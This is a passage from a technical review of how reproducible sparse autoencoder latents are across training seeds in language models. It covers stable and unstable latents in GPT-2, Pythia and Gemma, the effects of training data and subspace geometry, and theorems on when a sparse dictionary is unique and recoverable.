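In Gemma, the share of stable latents fell with width at all three layers. At layer 4 of GPT-2 and Pythia, wider dictionaries agreed better across seeds. At layer 7 of Pythia, the unstable share jumped from 9.6% to 46.8% when the width doubled, which looks out of place because the layers on either side had no similar jump. Training may have gone wrong at that width, for example because many latents died, but Gerasimov and colleagues say only that some Pythia settings depart from the general trend.

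These figures also suggest that latents don't necessarily become less reproducible as language models get larger. Gemma 2 2B is more than ten times the size of the other two models, yet it had the fewest unstable latents at almost every width. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs for Llama were wider than those for the small models, roughly in proportion to activation size, so their 30% figure could be due to dictionary width as much as model size.

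The unstable share can also differ several-fold between layers of the same model. In GPT-2 at 16,384 latents, it was 21.9% at layer 4, 8.0% at layer 7 and 3.1% at layer 10. Paulo and Belrose, working with MLP outputs in Pythia, instead found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers and less in the early layers and the last one.

Small differences in any of these comparisons are weak evidence, because results for the same SAE configuration can vary even within one paper. Gerasimov and colleagues give two sets of results for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents at layer 7 of GPT-2. In their comparison of SAE types, 9.8% of latents were unstable and 52.2% were stable. In their comparison of layers and widths, 8.0% were unstable and 44.7% were stable.

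### More training helps, up to a point

Longer training increased the overlap between seeds in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, and PW-MCC rose during training for all seven SAE types that Song and colleagues tested on Pythia. It was still rising for BatchTopK when training stopped, so some of the published figures would be higher with longer training.

Ghosh and colleagues' comparisons with their 500-million-token references show the effect of data in more detail. Matches in these comparisons follow Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

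| Model and SAE type | Strict matches at 5M tokens | At 25M | At 50M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |

Reconstruction converged much sooner. One way to measure it is to run the language model on the SAE's output and score how much of its ability to predict the next token it keeps, where 1 means all of it. For BatchTopK on Gemma, this score was within 0.007 of the reference on average at 5 million tokens, and within 0.002 at 50 million.

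Even the SAEs trained on little data were related to the reference. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings already gave the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK latents on Gemma, though the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. By 50 million tokens, the share had risen to 83%. Most latents seem to move towards a particular reference latent well before they closely match it. The shared starting weights probably contribute to this, so independent seeds would likely produce fewer matches at every budget.

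It is also unclear whether the improvement comes from more varied data or from more updates. Ghosh and colleagues describe the number of training steps as fixed, but also say they used each activation only once. At their batch size of 2,048, a single pass would take about 2,400 steps for 5 million tokens and 244,000 for 500 million. Training repeatedly on the same 5 million activations for as many steps as the 500-million-token run would separate the two effects.

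Gerasimov and colleagues measured agreement between independent seeds over a much longer range, from 10 million to 10 billion training tokens. In their main GPT-2 set-up, the share of unstable latents fell quickly at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents was still growing at 10 billion tokens, though more and more slowly. By then, further training mainly made latents that already recurred in some runs recur in nearly all of them.

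In the main set of SAEs, trained on 1 billion tokens, 9.8% of latents were unstable, so training on ten times as much data reduced that share by less than a fifth. The remaining unstable latents do not lack examples either. Unstable latents in the main set were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, which would be about 18 million activations each over 10 billion tokens.

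## Are the latents that fail to recur just noise?

If a lack of examples does not explain unstable latents, they could be accidents of the initial weights that correspond to nothing in the model, in which case a researcher can safely ignore them. They could also be one run's way of dividing up something every run has to reconstruct. Comparing latents one at a time would then understate how much the runs have in common.

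### Stable and unstable latents in GPT-2

The most direct evidence comes from the main set of 96 GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, each with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64.

| | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Share of tokens on which the average latent is active | 0.18% | 0.44% |
| Descriptions that contain "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
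| Descriptions that contain "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

Unstable latents are active less than half as often as stable ones, and they are rarely among the most strongly active. These rates imply that an average token activates about 38 stable latents, 3 unstable ones and 23 from the group in between.

Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B describe each latent from text that activates it. Typical unstable latents respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro" or contain "div", while typical stable ones respond to reflexive pronouns or to phrases like "no longer". The difference is clear enough that GPT-5, after seeing 100 labelled descriptions, sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy, although the prompt did not explain what the labels meant.

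Many unstable latents respond to recognisable patterns. Roughly 64% of them had descriptions that scored above 0.7 at predicting which passages activate the latent, compared with 77% of stable latents. This is only weak evidence that the unstable latents reflect something GPT-2 has learned, because SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 can also produce latents with high-scoring descriptions.

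These comparisons leave out the 38% of latents between the two groups. The average latent recurs in about 75% of the other runs, so this middle group must recur in roughly 60% of them. Between any two seeds, about 25% of latents have no counterpart. Unstable latents account for about 10 of those 25 points, and the middle group accounts for nearly all the rest. Most of the latents that fail to recur between two seeds are therefore not the ones that Gerasimov and colleagues studied most closely.

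Latents between the unstable and stable groups may also have less to do with spelling than the unstable ones. Among those that recur in 5% to 10% of runs, just above the cutoff for unstable latents, 20.5% of descriptions already contain "phrase" and only 20.9% contain "substring".

### Removing latents from the reconstruction

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much each group contributes to the reconstruction by setting either *N* randomly chosen stable latents or 4*N* unstable ones to zero. The 4*N* unstable latents have about 1.6 times as many activations in total (4 × 0.18 / 0.44), which helps make up for their lower strength. Removing the stable latents still reduced explained variance much more than removing the unstable ones, which reduced it only slightly.

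They then ran GPT-2 on the reduced reconstructions and measured its next-token loss, which is higher when the model predicts the text worse. The loss rose modestly without the unstable latents and considerably more without the stable ones.

The result for explained variance may mostly reflect that unstable latents are weaker. Removing a latent with activation *f* adds roughly *f*² to the squared error, so removing one that is half as strong adds about a quarter as much. The next-token loss is more informative because it depends on how the model uses the activations. The test more than compensates for how rarely unstable latents are active, so it is good evidence that they matter less, on average, each time they are active.

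The test doesn't show that every unstable latent is unimportant. If a latent were active on 0.18% of tokens and removing it raised the loss by 0.5 on each of them, the average loss would rise by only 0.0009. The test also removes randomly chosen latents in bulk, so a few important ones could go unnoticed among many that hardly matter.

Some evidence suggests that directions unlikely to reappear across seeds help with reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from latents that recurred fairly often across seeds and trained it briefly, some of the latents moved to directions that recur less often. They take this as a sign that such directions are useful, though a little random drift during training could have a similar effect.

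### One plane, two sets of axes

Suppose part of the model's activations lies in a plane, with points spread evenly in all directions. One SAE learns the horizontal and vertical axes, and another learns the two diagonals. Each axis or diagonal needs two latents, one for each direction along it, because a latent's activation cannot be negative.

For the point (3, 1), the SAE with horizontal and vertical axes has activations of 3 and 1. The SAE with diagonal axes has activations of 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 and 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstruct the point exactly with two active latents, and their L1 penalties are equal when averaged over points in all directions. Nothing in the loss favours either set of axes, so which set an SAE learns can depend on its initial weights. No latent in one SAE has an exact counterpart in the other, but both pairs of latents span the same plane.

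At a cosine of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, these latents would still just pass the usual threshold of 0.7. The same kind of rotation can lower the cosine further in more dimensions. In four, for example, each new axis can have a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest old one.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of this in the decoder directions of unstable latents. They began with effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of directions really uses. It is calculated from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the matrix whose columns are the directions, which measure how far the set extends along each of its main axes:

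$$\text{ER} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Bigr), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Effective rank depends on how evenly the singular values are distributed. It is 2 for two equal singular values, but about 1.4 if their shares are 0.9 and 0.1. In samples of equal size, the effective rank of the unstable latents was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, depending on how strictly Gerasimov and colleagues defined the group. For stable latents, it was 80% to 81%.

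They also tested whether different runs' unstable latents lie in the same subspace. They took the *r* main axes of the unstable latents from one seed, *a*, and measured how much of the unstable latents from another seed, *s*, those axes capture:

$$\frac{\lVert P_a(r)\,X_s\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s\rVert_F^2}.$$

Here the columns of $X_s$ are the unstable decoder directions from seed *s*, $P_a(r)$ projects onto the axes from seed *a*, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The axes from one seed captured the other seeds' unstable latents almost as well as their own axes did.

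However, this subspace is much larger than the plane in the example, since an effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 corresponds to about 450 to 500 dimensions. Two sets of directions could share a subspace of that size simply because GPT-2's activations vary more in some directions than in others. A stricter test would check whether axes from another seed's unstable latents fit better than axes from its stable latents or from the activations.

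A classifier gives better evidence that unstable latents occupy a region of their own. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. Its F1 score was about 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the cutoff for instability, and nearly as high on seeds it had not been trained on. Labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2. If unstable latents pointed in arbitrary directions, a classifier trained on one run would not work on another.

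### A test with known features

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether sharing a subspace is enough to make latents unstable. They generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty had generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features.

TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true directions poorly. But the subspaces they spanned together were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

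The crowding of features helps explain the result. Twenty evenly spaced directions in a plane are 18 degrees apart, so a latent halfway between two neighboring features misses only sin²(9°), or 2.4%, of the squared length of either one. An SAE's reconstruction therefore gets only a little worse when its latents point in slightly wrong directions.

But the geometry of a plane cannot explain a reappearance rate as low as 25% under the usual nearest-neighbour rule. If each run had 20 latents in random directions in the plane, more than 99% of them would have a neighbour in another run with a cosine of at least 0.7. If the test compared each latent with just one partner, the rate would be about 25%. Either the test worked that way, or many of the latents were outside the plane because they had mixed in other features. The contrast between the two kinds of feature is still informative, but the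 25% is weak evidence of how often such latents would recur in a real SAE.

The artificial data also contained more information about the 20 features than the SAEs used. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted what the other latents had reconstructed, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres matched the true features substantially better than the original latents did. But putting these centres into the dictionary and retraining the encoder did not improve explained variance. So at least some of the ambiguity came from the training objective, which did not favour the better directions.

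The clustering requires knowing the number of features in advance, so it is not practical for language models. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their experiment shows one possible mechanism and does not prove that this mechanism produces every unstable latent in a real SAE.

### Features with more than one dimension

Shared subspaces would arise naturally if some of a model's features have several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into simpler parts that are independent or never occur together. A feature for location could be reducible because latitude and longitude are independent, and a feature for dog breed because different breeds never occur together.

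Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features by grouping the decoder directions of GPT-2 SAEs into 1,000 clusters and reconstructing activations from one cluster at a time. At layer 7, the reconstructions from three clusters formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century.

Larger models use circles like these. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. In early layers, changing only the position on the circle affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation at that token. But Engels and colleagues found few other multidimensional features they could interpret, and were unsure whether this was because of their method or because models have few of them.

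Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds help explain why SAEs trained from different seeds learn different latents. A small group of latents can span a whole manifold, or many latents can tile it. Either way, many sets of latents may be equally good, and the seed can determine which one an SAE learns.

They did not test this by comparing seeds, but one of their experiments on artificial data fits a GPT-2 result. They trained TopK SAEs on mixtures of 48 known manifolds. When *k* was near 4, a compact group of latents could represent each manifold. At higher *k*, many redundant latents were active on each point. Redundancy gives the seed more influence over which latents an SAE learns, which could be one reason the share of stable TopK latents in GPT-2 falls as *k* rises.

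Circles are unlikely to be the main source of unstable latents, though. If an SAE has seven latents evenly spaced around the weekday circle, every direction in the circle's plane is within 26 degrees of a latent. Even if two such runs had their latents rotated as far out of alignment as possible, each latent would still have a match in the other run with a cosine similarity of 0.90.

Different runs may also have a reason to learn the same seven latents. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the weekday circle in three language models behaves more like seven separate points. When the researchers moved an activation around the circle at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each weekday but rapidly between weekdays.

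Time of day does not seem to fill the gaps between weekdays on the circle. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute at most, while an equally large move outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. If activations occur only near the seven weekdays, an SAE can represent each weekday with a single latent, and any other arrangement would need more active latents or reconstruct less well. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are naturally discrete, so their result may not apply to continuous features such as colour.

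The typical unstable latent in GPT-2 responds to parts of words, and spelling could involve many more dimensions than a circle. The description of one unstable latent lists words starting with "wa", "por" or "po". We would expect such an arbitrary grouping if each run divided up word fragments differently. Researchers could test this by checking whether another run's latents cover the same fragments in different combinations.

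### Similar spaces in different models

If subspaces are more reproducible than single latents, different language models might have similar subspaces too. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs from pairs of models. It paired latents that tend to be active on the same tokens, then compared how the latents in each SAE are arranged relative to one another. This avoids taking cosines between decoder directions from different models, which are undefined when the directions have different numbers of dimensions, as they usually do.

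Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds combinations of coordinates in the two spaces that are highly correlated across the pairs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether latents close together in one space are also close together in the other. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was only 0.195, but still far above the 0.0004 for random pairs. The two spaces thus share much of their overall structure, but distances between latents agree only loosely.

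Lan and colleagues found a similar pattern in latents about a single subject. For 24 pairs of latents about emotions in two Pythia models, SVCCA similarity was 0.83, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the pairs.

These results apply only to latents that have a good counterpart. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, required the rest to share at least one of their top tokens, and kept only one-to-one matches, which typically left about 20% of the pairs. The study is good evidence that latents with counterparts in another model are arranged similarly there. It provides little evidence about whether the unmatched latents share a subspace, and the filtering probably removed many of the kinds of latents that tend to be unstable in GPT-2.

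### Rare and weak latents can still matter

Suvorikova and colleagues also found that strong latents agree best between seeds. When they used optimal transport to measure the disagreement between seeds, the strongest latents, which together held half the energy, contributed only 16% to 29% of it. This fits the finding that stable latents account for most of the reconstruction. The weakest latents contribute a large share of the disagreement, even though the measure gives them little weight.

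A latent's energy also depends on the text, and a latent that is weak on general text can be much stronger on a particular subject. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs for a tiny story-writing model on stories about animals and stories about families. The SAEs differed from one another slightly more on the family stories, and about 64% of that increase came from changes in how energy was distributed among latents. With ten seeds, they found no clear difference between the two topics in three larger models, including GPT-2.

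Paulo and Belrose found a Supreme Court citation latent in only one run. Removing it would hardly affect the average loss on ordinary web text, but the latent might matter a great deal to someone studying how the model handles legal citations. Researchers could check by repeating the masking test on text relevant to each latent and measuring the loss only where that latent is active.

Another test could show whether different runs use different axes for the same subspace. Li compared the effects of removing matched latents one at a time. Researchers could instead remove all the unstable latents from each of two SAEs and compare how the model's output changes on each input. If the two runs have only divided up the same subspace differently, the effects should agree much better for whole groups than for single latents.

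## When does theory guarantee that only one dictionary fits the data?

More than one dictionary fits the data in the plane with two possible sets of axes. Well before anyone trained SAEs on language models, mathematicians had worked out conditions that guarantee only one dictionary fits.

Place *N* activation vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix *X*. If an SAE reconstructs all of them exactly, then, leaving out the biases,

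$$X = AF,$$

where the *M* columns of *A* are the decoder directions and each column of *F* holds the latent activations for one input. The literature on dictionary learning calls a column of *F* a code, and calls it *k*-sparse if at most *k* of its entries are nonzero. The problem is to find *A* and *F* from *X* alone.

Without a limit on *k*, any invertible matrix *R* gives another dictionary, *AR*, that fits the data as well as *A* does, because $X = (AR)(R^{-1}F)$. Sparsity rules out nearly all of these dictionaries. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that if *k* is smaller than *M*, the only invertible matrices that turn every *k*-sparse code into another *k*-sparse code are those that reorder and rescale its entries. Any other *R* would make some codes less sparse, although a particular dataset may not contain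 those codes.

It helps to keep three claims apart:

- **Unique codes:** given the dictionary, each activation has only one *k*-sparse code.
- **Unique dictionary:** given the data, only one dictionary fits, up to the order and scale of its directions.
- **Recovery:** a practical algorithm finds that dictionary.

Training with two different seeds will reliably produce the same, correct dictionary only if that dictionary is unique and training finds it. Even then, the codes could differ between seeds. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can produce different codes that reconstruct the data equally well.

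### When is a sparse code unique?

A dictionary with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ can express the point (1, 1) as either $d_1 + d_2$ or $\sqrt{2}\,d_3$. With *k* = 2, both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, √2) are therefore valid codes for that point. With *k* = 1, only (0, 0, √2) is valid, and every other point on the lines spanned by the three directions also has a single code, because no two of the directions are parallel.

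The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero although the weights are not all zero. In the example it is 3. Every *k*-sparse code is unique exactly when

$$\operatorname{spark}(A) > 2k,$$

a condition that Song and colleagues trace to a 2003 paper by David Donoho and Michael Elad. If two *k*-sparse codes give the same activation, their difference is a code with at most 2*k* nonzero entries that gives zero, so at most 2*k* directions are dependent. Conversely, if 2*k* or fewer directions are dependent, one can move half of the weighted sum to the other side of the equation and get two *k*-sparse codes for one activation.

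In *n* dimensions, any *n* + 1 directions are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can satisfy the condition only if *k* is at most *n*/2. In the example of the plane with two sets of axes, the SAE uses two active latents, which exceeds the limit of one. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so the limit is 384, and *k* = 64 is well below it.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary satisfies the condition if *n* is at least 2*k*. Checking a particular dictionary is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in general. With 16,384 latents and *k* = 64, there are more than 10³²³ sets of 128 directions to test.

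### From unique codes to a unique dictionary

Suppose the true directions are the three axes of three-dimensional space and *k* = 2. Every activation then lies on one of three planes, each containing two of the axes. Any other dictionary of three directions also has one plane for each pair of directions, and if it fits enough of the data, its planes must be the same three. Those planes meet in pairs along the axes, so the directions must be the same too. If the data fill only one plane, there are no intersections to determine the directions.

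Six points on each plane are enough. The other dictionary has only three pairs of directions, so at least two of the six points must use the same pair. If no two points lie on the same line through the origin, those two points determine the plane, so that pair of directions must span it.

Hillar and Sommer's theorem extends this to any width and any *k* below it. Each set of *k* directions spans a *k*-dimensional subspace, and there are $\binom{M}{k}$ such sets. Put $k\binom{M}{k}$ points on each subspace, placed so that any *k* of them span it. At least *k* of those points must use the same *k* directions of the other dictionary, so the two dictionaries have the same subspaces. Intersecting the subspaces gives smaller ones, and repeating this leads down to single lines. The spark condition ensures that two subspaces share only what their common directions span. The total number of points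 is

$$N = k\binom{M}{k}^2.$$

The theorem requires only the dictionary that generated the data to satisfy the spark condition. The other dictionary just has to have *M* directions and reproduce the data with *k*-sparse codes.

### How many samples are enough?

For 16 latents and *k* = 3, there are 560 possible combinations of three latents, and the formula gives 3 × 560² = 940,800 samples. Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 dictionaries have 16,384 latents and *k* = 64, for which the formula gives about 10³⁶³ samples, but their longest training runs used 10¹⁰ tokens.

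These numbers are sufficient, not necessary, and other versions of the theorem need far fewer samples.

| Guarantee | Sufficient samples | *M* = 16, *k* = 3 | *M* = 16,384, *k* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of codes that works for every suitable dictionary | $k\binom{M}{k}^2$ | 940,800 | 10³⁶³ |
| Random codes for one given dictionary, *k* + 1 per combination | $(k+1)\binom{M}{k}$ | 2,240 | 2 × 10¹⁸² |
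| Codes from only *M* combinations, with noise allowed | $M(k-1)\binom{M}{k} + M$ | 17,936 | 4 × 10¹⁸⁶ |

The first two rows come from Hillar and Sommer, and the last from Garfinkle and Hillar. The last row is the most relevant to real data, because no dataset could contain all 10¹⁸⁰ or so combinations of 64 latents. Garfinkle and Hillar arrange the latents in a circle and use only the *M* runs of *k* consecutive latents. Each latent belongs to *k* runs and is the only latent in all of them, which is enough to identify its direction.

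Most of the remaining samples are there to cover the worst case, in which the other dictionary spreads its codes as evenly as possible over all combinations. In Garfinkle and Hillar's small simulations, a small fraction of the number that guarantees uniqueness was nearly always enough. Nobody has established how many samples are necessary in general, so a guarantee that requires as many as 10³⁶³ samples is not evidence that a real SAE's dictionary isn't unique.

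### Noise and extra latents

Real SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that the dictionary is still nearly unique if the errors are small. If two dictionaries give reconstructions that differ by at most ε on every sample, then after suitable matching and rescaling, their directions satisfy

$$\lVert d_j - s_j\, d'_{\pi(j)} \rVert \le C\,\varepsilon,$$

where π gives the partner of each direction and $s_j$ its scale. Halving the error therefore halves the largest possible difference between the directions. However, the result holds only when ε is below a certain limit. Both that limit and the constant *C* depend on the true dictionary and codes, and computing them can take exponential time. For a real SAE, the theorem therefore gives no usable figure for how similar two dictionaries should be.

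A related result covers dictionaries that minimise the total number of active latents while keeping the error within a given limit. This criterion is closer to the JumpReLU objective, which also penalises L0.

The theorem also covers comparisons between widths. If the true dictionary has *M* directions, a narrower one cannot fit the data to within the required error. A wider one with *M*′ directions must contain at least

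$$M - (r-1)(M'-M)$$

of the true directions, where *r* is the number of combinations in which each direction appears. For example, arrange 16 features in a four-by-four grid and let each row and each column be a combination of four. Then *r* = 2, and a dictionary of 18 latents that fits the data must contain at least 14 of the features.

When *k* > 1, *r* must be at least 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing once *M*′ reaches 2*M*. With the circular arrangement and *k* = 64, adding 261 latents to a dictionary of 16,384 is enough to remove the guarantee. The widths in the GPT-2 layer 8 suite and Gemma Scope differ by a factor of two or more, so even if the narrower dictionary of a pair were exactly right, the theorem would not guarantee that any of its latents recur in the wider one.

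### Can an efficient algorithm find the dictionary?

A proof that only one dictionary fits the data doesn't help if training stops at a different one. Hillar and Sommer leave convergence as a separate problem and note that it is hard to prove because the error usually has many local minima.

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) prove in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* that a square dictionary, which has as many directions as dimensions, is unique with high probability given a number of random samples proportional to *n* log *n*. When codes are very sparse, it takes about that many samples just for every direction to appear once, so the requirement could not be much lower. This is good evidence that random data require far fewer samples than the combinatorial counts, at least in the square case.

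Their algorithm relies on a square dictionary being invertible. Each row of *F*, which lists one latent's activations over all samples, is then a weighted sum of the rows of *X*. Mixing two rows of *F* usually gives more nonzero entries than either has alone, so the sparsest weighted sums of the rows of *X* are the rows of *F*. The algorithm looks for them by solving a series of linear programs. It provably succeeds with a number of samples proportional to *n*² log² *n*, if at most about √*n* latents are active on each sample.

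SAE dictionaries usually have many more directions than dimensions. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, give an efficient algorithm for that case. It requires an incoherent dictionary, in which the dot product of any two unit-length directions is at most μ/√*n* for some small μ. It works in three steps:

1. Compare samples in pairs. Two samples with no direction in common have a dot product near zero, so a large dot product shows that they share one.
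2. Use these comparisons to find groups of samples that all contain the same direction. Each sample belongs to several groups.
3. Find the direction along which each group varies most. This is a first estimate of the shared dictionary direction, which the algorithm then refines.

With random codes, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. For 16,384 latents and *k* = 4, it is around 10⁸, up to a constant factor, compared with about 4 × 10³¹ from Hillar and Sommer's general formula. The method also tolerates random noise. But *k* can be at most a constant times √*n*/(μ log *n*). For GPT-2, where *n* = 768, that expression is only about 4 even with μ = 1, whereas SAEs often use 32 or 64 active latents.

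Researchers train SAEs by gradient descent, not with either of these algorithms. The proofs show that recovery can be computationally feasible, but not that SAE training achieves it.

### Applying the theorem to TopK SAEs

Song and colleagues use Hillar and Sommer's theorem to argue that TopK SAEs can learn the same dictionary from any seed. They give three conditions that together are sufficient:

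- Every code is *k*-sparse, which TopK guarantees.
- The reconstruction error is zero on data that include a set of samples rich enough for the theorem.
- The encoder inverts the decoder on sparse codes. If *E* is the encoder, then *E*(*Af*) = *f* for every *k*-sparse code *f*.

The encoder condition implies the spark condition. If two different codes gave the same activation, the encoder would have to return both, but it gives only one output for each input. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, derives the encoder condition from zero error and the assumption that every *k*-sparse code occurs for some training input. A finite dataset cannot literally satisfy that assumption, because there are infinitely many codes.

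The encoder condition is also stricter than the theorem requires, since almost every dictionary has a large enough spark when *n* is at least 2*k*. An ordinary SAE cannot meet the condition exactly when *k* is 2 or more, because $W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}}$ would have to be the identity matrix, which is impossible with more latents than dimensions.

Researchers can measure how closely an SAE meets the conditions on the error and the encoder, but they can't check whether the data are rich enough, because that depends on the unknown true codes. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on language models as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a consequence of the theorem.

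A test of this idea used artificial data with 16 random directions in 8 dimensions. Each of the 50,000 samples combined three of these directions, with strengths drawn from a normal distribution. After one-to-one matching, the mean absolute cosine between learned and true directions was 0.97 for a TopK SAE with the correct *k* = 3 and 0.63 for a standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. Both SAEs had 16 latents. Agreement between five seeds followed a similar course to this cosine during training and ended close to the same values.

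In this test, the true dictionary is almost certainly the only one of its width that fits the data exactly with three active latents. Random directions satisfy the spark condition here because twice the number of active latents is six, which is less than the eight dimensions of the data. The 50,000 samples also provide about 89 for each of the 560 combinations of latents, when four would be enough. The standard SAE therefore did poorly because it failed to find the true dictionary, not because other dictionaries fit equally well. More training would probably not have helped, since its score had reached 0.72 and then fallen to 0.63.

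The standard SAE's score of 0.63 may be little better than chance. In eight dimensions, a random direction typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.68 with the nearest of 16 other random directions, though one-to-one matching lowers that figure somewhat.

But the test may have put the standard SAE at a disadvantage. Half of the feature strengths are negative, and a ReLU cannot produce negative activations, so 16 latents are too few to represent all 16 features in both directions. The encoder in Song and colleagues' proof can return negative values. If the tested TopK SAE could too, that might explain much of its advantage. In a larger artificial test with 4,096 features, Nelson and colleagues raised the agreement between TopK SAEs trained from different seeds from 0.61 to 0.94 by allowing negative activations.

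## Why do trained sparse autoencoders fall outside those guarantees?

The uniqueness theorems assume that an SAE has the right width and *k*, that features occur in enough different combinations, and that training finds a dictionary with almost no error. An SAE trained on a language model may meet none of these conditions.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of the same data approach the same dictionary as the data grow. The proof assumes that the loss on the sample approaches the loss over all possible data, that training finds the lowest loss on its sample, and that only one dictionary has the lowest loss overall. Two runs with different seeds but identical data minimise the same loss, so sampling differences can't explain why they disagree. Either several dictionaries fit about equally well, or training stops before it reaches the best one.

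### Too many latents or too few

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so nobody can set an SAE's width to match. Song and colleagues trained some SAEs with twice as many latents as features and others with far too few. In both tests, all features were equally common, and each of the 50,000 samples combined eight of them.

| Latents | True features | Match to the true features | Agreement between runs (PW-MCC) |
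|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Runs with spare latents find the features but use the extra latents differently, whereas runs with too few latents don't find the features properly. If each run had cleanly learned 80 of the 800 features, the match to the true features would be 1, and two runs would share only about eight latents by chance. A match of 0.75 suggests that many latents blend several features. Part of the gap between 0.75 and the 0.60 match between runs is due to chance, because each latent's best match is chosen from 800 true directions but from only 80 latents in another run.

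Features in language are not equally common. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the *i*-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into ten clusters of 80. For each sample, they chose a cluster with probability $p_i \propto 1/i$ and combined eight features from it. The 80 latents then divided themselves among the clusters roughly as

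$$D_i \approx 80\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.34,$$

where $D_i$ is the number of latents for cluster *i*. Because β is above 1, common clusters get more than their share. The most common cluster occurs ten times as often as the rarest but gets about 22 times as many latents, 36 against one or two. Even 36 latents are less than half of what its 80 features need.

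Song and colleagues also built a larger version with 50,000 clusters of eight features each and trained an SAE with only 1,000 latents. If the latents were divided among clusters by the same rule, the 20 or so most common clusters would each have more latents than features. Clusters beyond roughly the hundredth would each have less than one latent for all eight features, and the seed could easily determine which of those features get a latent or how the SAE blends them. In this experiment, agreement between runs did rise with how often latents were active. A single dictionary can therefore be too wide for common features and too narrow for rare ones, and changing its width only moves the boundary between those two groups.

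It is unclear how much of the disagreement between real SAEs comes from rare features. On Pythia-160M, rarely active latents account for little of it. But a latent that blends many rare features is active more often than any one of them, so rare features could still explain some of the unmatched latents that activate at ordinary rates.

### Features that always occur together

In the uniqueness proofs, a direction is identifiable if it is the only one that several combinations share. Nested features break this condition. If "labrador" never occurs without "dog", any two inputs that share "labrador" also share "dog". The data then can't distinguish a pure "labrador" direction from a mixture of "labrador" and "dog", and absorption gives an equally exact dictionary with fewer active latents.

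Correlated features sometimes occur apart, so enough data could identify them in principle. But if they rarely occur apart, the inputs that separate them contribute little to the loss, and an autoencoder can reach a low loss without representing those inputs correctly.

However, nesting does not necessarily make runs with different seeds learn different features, because the training objective rewards absorption in every run. Nesting is a bigger threat to recovering the true features than to recurrence.

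### Training can stop at a worse solution

An SAE's loss is not convex, so training from different starting points can lead to different solutions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) analyses a simplified loss without biases or a sparsity penalty. As long as each latent keeps responding to the same features, this loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed. It is not convex in both together.

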